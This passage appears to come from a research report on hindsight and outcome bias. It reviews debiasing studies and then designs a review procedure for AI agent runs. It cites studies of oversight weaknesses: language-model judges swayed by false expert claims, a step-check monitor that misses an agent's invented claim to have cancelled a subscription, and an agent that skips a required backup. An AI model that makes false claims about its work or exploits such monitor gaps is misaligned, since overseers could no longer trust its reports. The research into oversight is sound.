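| One ending | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| One ending, after making a forecast | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Both endings, with one identified as real | Not significant | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending and an expert's estimate of the risk | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |
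| Two farmers side by side, one with each ending | Not significant | Small | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Forecasting produced only small reductions in this experiment, and none was statistically reliable. In the car story, it worked better for probabilities than for blame, where the effect was larger with a forecast (0.68) than without one (0.52). An earlier study by Karlovac and Darley found that forecasting worked, so the evidence conflicts.

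The participants had made their forecasts only minutes earlier, yet many evidently didn't feel bound by them. A recorded forecast may therefore be more useful for replacing the later estimate than for influencing it. A reviewer who needs to know how risky a decision looked at the time can use the recorded forecast instead of making a new estimate, although the forecast may be wrong too.

An expert's estimate had a much stronger effect. An expert witness testified in court that there had been a 5% chance of a flood. Participants then gave similar probabilities whether or not the flood happened, and the difference in their negligence ratings was no longer significant. More than half of them still put the chance above 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń ran this version as a separate experiment, so comparing it with the first row is less reliable than comparing groups within one experiment.

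People still blamed Ms. Russel more when the flood came. They saw the risk as roughly the same in both versions, so hindsight bias can't explain much of the remaining difference. Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles support the same conclusion, since everyone knew the odds and winning still improved the ratings. Stating the odds works well against hindsight bias but leaves some outcome bias.

Someone must also know the odds. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should carefully choose the experts who estimate them, because the experts' figures are so influential. If the true chance had been 20%, a confident witness who said 5% would presumably have been just as persuasive.

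The last column needs separate treatment because punishing a worse accident more severely can be reasonable. About half the participants who compared the two farmers thought the farmers deserved different punishments, even though only the weather had caused their different results. Eliminating the effect of the result on punishment is therefore not necessarily the right goal.

### Accountability, training and more reviewers

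People sometimes think more carefully when they know they will have to justify themselves, but the benefit depends on what they have to justify. *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) compared people who expected to be evaluated on how they reached their judgments with people who expected to be evaluated only on accuracy. Accountability for the procedure improved some aspects of people's judgments, while accountability for accuracy did not help.

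In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that holding people accountable encourages self-critical thinking only if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves, and if they don't know what their audience wants to hear. Otherwise they tend to defend a decision they have already made or say what will please the audience.

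This research is only indirectly relevant to a reviewer who knows that a run succeeded. It mostly concerns how well people make their own judgments, and doesn't show that having to justify a rating makes a reviewer give less credit for luck. Knowing the result could also influence the reviewer's justification, even if the justification is convincing.

Evidence on training against hindsight bias is discouraging. In *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing*, Pohl and Hell explained the bias to participants and tested them more than once, but the bias did not decrease. This was a laboratory exercise, and a longer course with practice in people's own work might do better. Professional experience alone doesn't seem to help. According to Conklin, judges show as much hindsight bias as laypeople and may respond less to attempts to correct it.

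Asking a group doesn't reliably help either. Conklin's participants judged alone, unlike a real jury, and he defends this by citing research in which deliberation did little to reduce hindsight bias. If every member of a group knows the result, they may all make the same error and have nobody to correct them.

### Comparing cases side by side

When a judge sees two people make the same choice with different results, it should be obvious that luck made the difference. In Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story, most participants who saw both farmers side by side blamed them equally, and about 79% gave estimates of the chance of a flood for the two farmers that were within five points of each other. But a minority still blamed the unlucky farmer more, so the average effect of the outcome on blame fell only from 0.70 to 0.49. In the car story, 86% blamed the two drivers equally.

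Comparison can also make outcome bias worse. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, asked people to evaluate someone whose fair intentions led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both together. People gave the results more weight when they judged the two together, although the researchers had expected the comparison to draw attention to intentions.

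People who judged one person at a time also paid more attention to intentions when estimating the value of dealing with that person again. In another of the five experiments, they were less influenced by results when recommending how much money to give to investment managers.

The farmers in Kneer and Skoczeń's study did exactly the same thing, so participants could only point to the result to explain a difference in blame, whereas the two people in Sezer and colleagues' study differed in both intentions and results. Results are often easier to compare than intentions, so judging the two people together may have made the results more prominent. In the last experiment, participants who judged both people were less biased if the researchers emphasized the intentions before revealing the results. Sezer and colleagues take this as a sign that judging two people together makes it harder to pay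 attention to intentions.

*When Performance Trumps Gender Bias: Joint Versus Separate Evaluation* (Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman, 2016), a study of hiring and promotion, also found that evaluators relied more on individual performance and less on gender stereotypes when they compared candidates directly. The evaluators in that study were supposed to use the information that was easy to compare, whereas an easily compared result can distract someone judging a process.

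Gino co-wrote Sezer's paper, so the misconduct findings against her raise the question of who handled its data. Many Co-Authors, a project that traces the origin of data in papers Gino co-wrote, publishes statements from her three co-authors on Sezer's paper. All three say that Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of the experiments, and that Sezer and Zhang collected and analyzed all of it. This removes one reason for doubt, but an independent replication would provide better support.

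### Hiding the result

Outcome blinding hides the result from the judge so that it can't influence the judgment. The most direct evidence comes from Brownback and Kuhn's die game, in which hiding the roll made employers' punishments track the worker's effort about twice as closely. The game measured outcome bias, not hindsight bias. Blinding was also unusually easy in this game, because employers could see exactly what the worker had done but couldn't predict the roll from it.

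**Split trials.** Blinding is harder in court. In a split trial, jurors first hear only what the defendant did and decide whether it was negligent. They hear about the injuries only if they find negligence. Conklin reports mixed results from studies of whether this reduces hindsight bias. Defendants win more often in split trials, but this may be because jurors are less biased or because they feel less sympathy for someone whose injuries they haven't heard about.

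Jurors can also guess what the court is hiding, because people seldom sue when nothing has gone wrong. The injured person may have to testify in the first stage, perhaps in a wheelchair or a neck brace. Conklin adds that some witnesses would have to appear twice, and he doubts that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Hiding a result is likely to work better if reviewers examine cases with good and bad results in the same way, since they then can't infer the result from the fact that a case is under review.

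**Registered reports.** For a registered report, a scientific journal reviews the research question and planned methods before the researchers collect their data. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result. Reviewers therefore can't base that decision on whether the hypothesis turned out to be right.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. This large gap doesn't measure reviewers' outcome bias, because other factors could widen it even if reviewers judged quality the same way in both formats. The study was not randomized, so researchers may have chosen the registered format for riskier hypotheses or for attempts to replicate doubtful findings.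 The format also gives researchers less reason to search their data for a positive result or leave a negative one unpublished.

Blinding protects a rating only while the judge doesn't know the result. The participants who forecast a flood changed their estimates once they knew the ending, and a reviewer could do the same with a rating. For the protection to last, the blind rating has to be locked, or at least any change to it has to require a reason. A good reason might be that the result revealed something the decision maker knew but the record left out.

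Vivid evidence can increase hindsight bias. Conklin cites a 2006 experiment on road accidents in which computer animations produced more than twice as much hindsight bias as text with a diagram. Roese and Vohs warn that new tools for visualizing data could have a similar effect.

### Rules about procedure

Another way to limit both biases is to have reviewers judge how a decision was made rather than how it turned out. Under the business judgment rule in American company law, courts presume that directors made a decision in good faith, with adequate information and in the honest belief that it served the company, and they don't ask whether they would have made the same choice. A shareholder who sues because the decision lost money has to overcome this presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly careless in gathering information.

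This removes the need for the estimate that hindsight bias distorts. Under a similar procedural rule, jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge case would ask only whether the city had studied the danger and considered hiring an operator. They might still exaggerate the chance of a flood, but their verdict would depend less on that estimate. Hal Arkes, the psychologist who conducted the experiment with neuropsychologists, and the law professor Cindy Schipani have considered a comparable good-faith standard for other negligence cases.

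Under the rule, courts can also fault directors for a bad process when the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting with little information, even though the buyer had offered well above the market price of the shares.

The business judgment rule is meant to protect directors from hindsight, but also to encourage them to take reasonable risks and to keep judges from running companies. Courts could have kept it for the last two reasons alone, so its survival isn't evidence that it reduces bias. An experiment would have to show that judges who apply the rule are less affected by results. They could still be biased when they decide how much information was enough, since almost any investigation looks inadequate after a disaster. The rule also protects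 directors who followed the procedure but made a foolish choice.

### The methods compared

| Method | Bias addressed | Setting | Size of effect | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Hindsight | Mock trials, patent cases | None detected; 57.7% against 56.0% found negligence in the flood trial | Fair: several experiments agree |
| Warning before the facts | Hindsight | Mock jurors | Estimates fell from 56.0% to 41.9% | Weak: one experiment without a no-outcome control |
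| Warning that using the result is unfair | Outcome | Audit lawsuits | Reduced the bias; a weaker warning didn't | Limited: one experiment |
| One reason for each possible answer | Hindsight | Neuropsychologists | Fewer people showed the bias | Fair: one experiment with professionals and a no-outcome control |
| Listing ten alternatives | Hindsight | Students | Bias rose from 9.9 to 19.7 points | Fair: small experiments, but several found a backfire |
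| Seeing both possible endings | Hindsight | Online participants | No significant effect of the ending on probability | Good: preregistered, two stories |
| Seeing both possible endings | Outcome | Online participants | Effect on blame fell from 0.94 to 0.48 in the flood story | Good: preregistered, two stories |
| Forecast beforehand | Hindsight | Online participants | Effect on probability fell from 0.66 to 0.57 in the flood story | Fair: preregistered, but studies conflict |
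| Forecast beforehand | Outcome | Online participants | Effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.56 in one story and rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in the other | Fair: preregistered, no reliable benefit |
| Expert's estimate of the risk | Hindsight | Online participants | Effect on probability fell from 0.66 to 0.10 in the flood story | Good: preregistered, two stories, but compared across experiments |
| Expert's estimate of the risk | Outcome | Online participants | Effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.38 in the flood story | Good: as above |
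| Accountability for procedure | Neither directly | Laboratory judgments | Some improvement in people's own judgments | Indirect |
| Explaining the bias and repeated testing | Hindsight | Laboratory | No reduction | Limited |
| Comparing identical conduct | Outcome | Online participants | Effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.49 in the flood story | Good: preregistered, two stories |
| Comparing conduct that differs | Outcome | Evaluations of other people | Made the bias worse | Fair: several experiments, no independent replication |
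| Deciding before the result is known | Outcome | Die game with real money | Punishments tracked effort about twice as closely | Good for this game, untested for complex work |
| Split trials | Hindsight | Legal cases | Mixed | Weak: jurors can guess that someone was hurt |
| Registered reports | Neither directly | Psychology journals | 44% positive results, against 96% in ordinary articles | Indirect: not randomized |
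| Business judgment rule | Both, in principle | Company law | Unknown | Legal argument, without an experimental test |

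## How could an approval procedure for agent runs reduce the bias?

The debiasing methods that did best in other settings mostly changed what judges saw, or when they saw it. An approval procedure could do the same for agent runs. Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure of this kind, and the six steps below have unequal support:

| Step | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the process criteria and accepted risks before the run | Other fields, with indirect evidence from agent studies |
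| 2. Show the reviewer the trace without the result | The die game, with indirect evidence from automated judges |
| 3. Record a process rating and lock it | Reasoning, based on how people revise forecasts |
| 4. Reveal the result and decide separately whether to accept the work | Reasoning alone |
| 5. Draw successful runs at random for full review | Reasoning, plus agent studies in which people examined successes poorly |
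| 6. Widen permissions on process ratings as well as success counts | Reasoning, plus benchmarks in which successes concealed violations |

### Writing the criteria first

Before the agent touches the customer table, the engineer writes down what it must do and which risks the company accepts:

- The agent makes a backup and confirms that it is readable before converting anything.
- It keeps the old table until a person accepts the new one.
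- The company accepts up to an hour of downtime.
- The company doesn't accept a risk of permanent data loss that a backup would remove. Without a backup, the estimated risk is 8%.

The last two items are meant to counter hindsight bias. If the site goes down for forty minutes, a reviewer can see that the company had accepted that risk, and the 8% estimate is still on record if the migration goes smoothly. Stating the odds reduced hindsight bias in the negligence experiments, but the engineer should also note where her figure came from, in case it is wrong.

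People can also change what they want after the agent has finished some or all of the task, as several participants did in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Such changes can be sensible, so the engineer should be able to amend her list, recording the date and her reason. She also can't foresee every choice the agent will face. The researchers' display therefore separated requirements, which a user can list in advance, from assumptions the agent makes as it works.

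A written list also helps a reviewer notice what is missing. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) examined 154 traces from a coding agent and classed 101 as defective. Omissions were the largest group, with 76. In one case, a fix should have made a program reject the number 1, but the program still accepted it because Python treats 1 as equal to "true". These omissions were in the finished code, so the figures don't show how often agents skip precautions such as making a backup.

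### A trace without its ending

A second engineer, who doesn't know how the migration ended, now reads the trace. Hiding the result reduced outcome bias in the die game, but a trace often shows how the run ended. The agent may announce success in its last message, or the trace may continue after a failure with error messages and attempts at repair.

Removing the run report is therefore not enough. The software could end every trace at the last irreversible action, which here is the conversion. For anything the agent should do afterwards, such as comparing row counts, it could show the reviewer only whether the agent did it. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of evaluations of agents' work, goes further by having an automated judge rate each step using only what the agent had at that point and what it did next. This is meant to imitate live monitoring rather than reduce outcome bias, but it would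 also suit a reviewer who has to judge choices by what the agent could have known.

To find out whether the blinding works, the company could ask reviewers to guess each run's result after rating the process. Most runs succeed, so a reviewer who always guesses "success" will usually be right. The company would therefore need to check whether reviewers guess "failure" more often for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded. Even if they do, they may have inferred the failure from a bad process rather than from a clue about the result.

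Automated reviewers can also be swayed by what they are told. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as judges of agent runs. The judges could read the whole trace, run code and query databases. The researchers then told each judge that a domain expert had already reached a confident verdict, always the opposite of the judge's own. This note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database migration had arrived but still failed the run. False claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks. The reverse was true on the fifth, a set of coding tasks.

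The note was a false opinion about the run, not a true report of its result, so the experiment measures deference rather than outcome bias. Brown and colleagues also argue against simply hiding earlier verdicts from judges, because some of those verdicts are right. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had judged a run wrongly, the note led it to correct its verdict 30% of the time. Warning the model not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also reduced helpful ones from 30% to 12%. A judge that recorded its own verdict first and then had to cite evidence for any change might keep more of the helpful corrections, but Brown and colleagues did not test this.

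Withholding news of a failure can also do harm. If the migration has damaged the live table, somebody has to start repairing it at once. The alarm should go to an on-call engineer, while the reviewer who rates the process isn't told. An engineer who works alone can't split the work this way, so she should repair the table first and note on her process rating that she already knew the result.

### Keeping the table and rejecting the method

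The reviewer rates the missing backup, and the software locks her rating, though she can add a correction if the result brings new facts. The finished record might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| How good was the process? (before the result) | 2 out of 10. No backup, and no sign in the trace of another copy |
| How did the run end? | All rows arrived, and 50 customer records compared with the old table were intact |
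| Should the company keep the new table? | Yes |
| May the agent use this method again? | No. It must make a backup first |
| Did the result change the process rating? | No |

Discarding a good table wouldn't undo the risk the agent took, and repeating the migration would create a new risk. But keeping the table may not be enough. If the agent had read a file of passwords during the migration, the company would still have to change them.

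*ROSS* (2026), a method for training models on their own earlier runs, includes a similar rule for reviewing steps. A confirmed error still counts as an error if the run later succeeds, and a reasonable exploratory action doesn't count as one because it found nothing. A reviewer following this rule wouldn't fault an agent for spending twenty minutes testing a backup that turned out to be intact. The rule is a precedent for separating the two judgments, but it isn't evidence that separating them reduces bias in people.

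The rejection also has to reach the next run. Some agents write lessons from past runs and read them before new ones, and these lessons can reflect luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models 256 invented tasks, each with a more reliable and a less reliable tool. In one condition, the previous run had used the more reliable tool and failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with both tools' long-term records, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

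Telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome lowered the rate to 7.5%. The rate was 3.1% with another version, which used the same instruction after both successes and failures and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change. Nakayashiki found no comparable effect after a lucky success with the worse tool, which is the closer parallel to the missing backup. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents may abandon good methods after bad luck than that they keep bad ones after good luck. In either case, the engineer could write the lesson herself from the locked process rating.

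### Drawing successes at random

Few companies would have time to review every run this way. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants took just under four minutes per answer on average for short web tasks. At that speed, reviewing 1,000 runs would take about 63 hours and reviewing a random tenth of them would take a little over six, though traces of long coding runs would take longer.

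The software should choose a random sample of runs to review, because people tend to look when something has visibly gone wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues found that a visible failure could make people start checking carefully again, but it was unclear from their interviews whether the effect lasted. Random sampling continues through a long series of successes, when approvers are least inclined to open a trace.

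For the blind ratings, the company should sample successful and failed runs at the same rate. Reviewing every failure but only some of the successes would undermine the blinding. Suppose 92 of 100 runs succeed, and the company reviews all eight failures and one success in ten. Nearly half of the roughly 17 traces the reviewer sees would come from failed runs, so she would begin each one expecting trouble. The company can still investigate every failure separately.

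The review rate can depend on anything known before the run. A company might review every migration of a live database, one in ten ordinary code changes, and hardly any edits to scratch files.

### What automated step checks add

A language model can read far more traces than a person can, but it's hard to tell how well it detects flaws. To measure this, Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built an artificial refund desk. A scripted agent followed the procedure perfectly: it identified the customer, looked up the order and the refund policy, checked eligibility, and then paid the refund or passed the case to a human. Mohammadi then changed one thing in a run to create a faulty copy. The test set contained 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 for each of six types of fault.

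One judge received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Another, using the same 14-billion-parameter model, received the whole trace and instructions to check each step.

| What was wrong | Visible in the reply? | Flagged from the reply alone | Flagged by the step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Looked up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% |
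| Refunded without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunded the wrong amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stopped before finishing | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| Nothing (clean runs) | | 33% | 0% |

The 74% in the third row looks like a respectable detection rate, but the judge couldn't have detected anything. A run without the eligibility check had exactly the same request and reply as its clean twin, so the judge flagged both or neither. Mohammadi therefore uses a paired measure:

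paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean twins flagged.

This measure is zero for the reply-only judge on all four hidden types of fault, and 1, the highest possible value, for the step check. It can also be used to identify a judge that flags everything. A smaller model with the same step-check instructions caught 99% of the faults but also flagged every clean run.

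The instructions mattered as well as the trace. When the 14-billion-parameter model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its score on the hidden faults fell from 1 to 0.69. It still caught every refund made without an eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 cases where the agent looked up the wrong thing. This suggests, though only by analogy, that giving an approver the trace isn't enough if the approval form covers only whether the job is done.

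The step check was poor at catching invented promises. It flagged an invented voucher all 8 times, but flagged the other three false promises only once in 42 runs. One reply claimed that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The trace showed no cancellation, yet the judge reported that everything was in order. Checking the steps therefore doesn't replace checking what the agent told the customer.

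The step check raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty. The step check, which caught about 86% of all the faults, would flag around 43 of them. At a false alarm rate of 3.6%, it would also flag about 34 of the 950 sound runs. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would then be only about 0.55.

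These results all come from one simulated refund desk, with a single planted fault per run. Mohammadi also let the 14-billion-parameter model run the desk 60 times. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step check flagged 6 of the 13, along with 4 of the other 47 runs. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the other 47. So the near-perfect results on planted faults didn't carry over to the faults the agent made on its own.

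How many false alarms a company should tolerate depends on what it is looking for. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of database deletions, which are rare and easy for a person to confirm. An automated search for them should miss as few as possible, even if it raises some false alarms. A company that wants to measure how often its agents skip a required step has to limit both kinds of error, because false alarms would inflate the figure.

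The company can also compare the flags with the runs' results. If a step check flags almost only failed runs, it adds little to what the approver already knows. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for a tool that looks for faults in benchmark tasks. On most benchmarks, a noticeable share of the most serious flags concerned tasks the agent had passed. Those flags were about the tasks, not the agents' conduct, but the same comparison would work for process flaws.

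### Planting known faults

The company could also use the paired measure on human reviewers. It would take real traces, make a copy of each with one known fault, such as a deleted backup step, and mix both versions into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers reject 15 of 20 faulty copies and 5 of the 20 sound originals, the difference is 50 percentage points. The 75% detection rate alone would overstate how well they distinguish faulty traces from sound ones.

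*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small test of this kind for an AI auditor. It used 12 programming tasks, each in a clean version and a version with a planted defect. All 24 versions passed their formal checks, so the auditor could not rely on those checks to find the defects. On its first attempt, it found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted every clean version. With so few tasks, the true detection rate could be between about 55% and 95%. A human expert who inspected the planted defects took about five minutes per pair.

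If human reviewers are tested this way, none of them should see both twins, because the difference would give the fault away. The planted traces should be recordings, so that approving one can't damage a live system. Reviewers should know that the company plants faults, but not where, and knowing this may make them more careful than usual. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, as they were for Mohammadi's step check. Reviewers who score well may therefore still miss real faults, so a poor score is more informative than a good one.

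Such a test should include some runs with a sensible trace but a wrong result, since runs like these misled several participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The table still needs a separate test even when the process gets a high rating.

### Widening permissions

Suppose the agent has now completed many migrations, and the engineer is considering letting it do them without asking. If she looked only at success counts, she might agree after twenty good results. Under this procedure, she also looks at the blind process ratings of similar runs. If one of them shows that the agent skipped the backup, she keeps the permission check, however well the migrations turned out.

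Twenty clean reviews can rule out a very high rate of flaws, but not a rate of one in ten. If 14% of the agent's runs were flawed, a random sample of 20 would still contain no flawed runs about 5% of the time (0.86^20), so 14% is roughly the upper limit she can infer with 95% confidence. If reviewers catch only half of the planted faults, that limit rises to 28%. Even with perfect reviewers, she would need about 300 clean reviews to bring it down to 1%.

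For a fault as simple as the missing backup, a rule in the software would be safer than any realistic number of reviews. The database could refuse to convert a live table until a readable backup exists. The agent could then have permission to do migrations unsupervised. But strict rules also have drawbacks. When Mohammadi wrote one that required the exact sequence of steps in the refund procedure, it flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the original checker had passed, most of them because the agent had handed the case to a human more than once.
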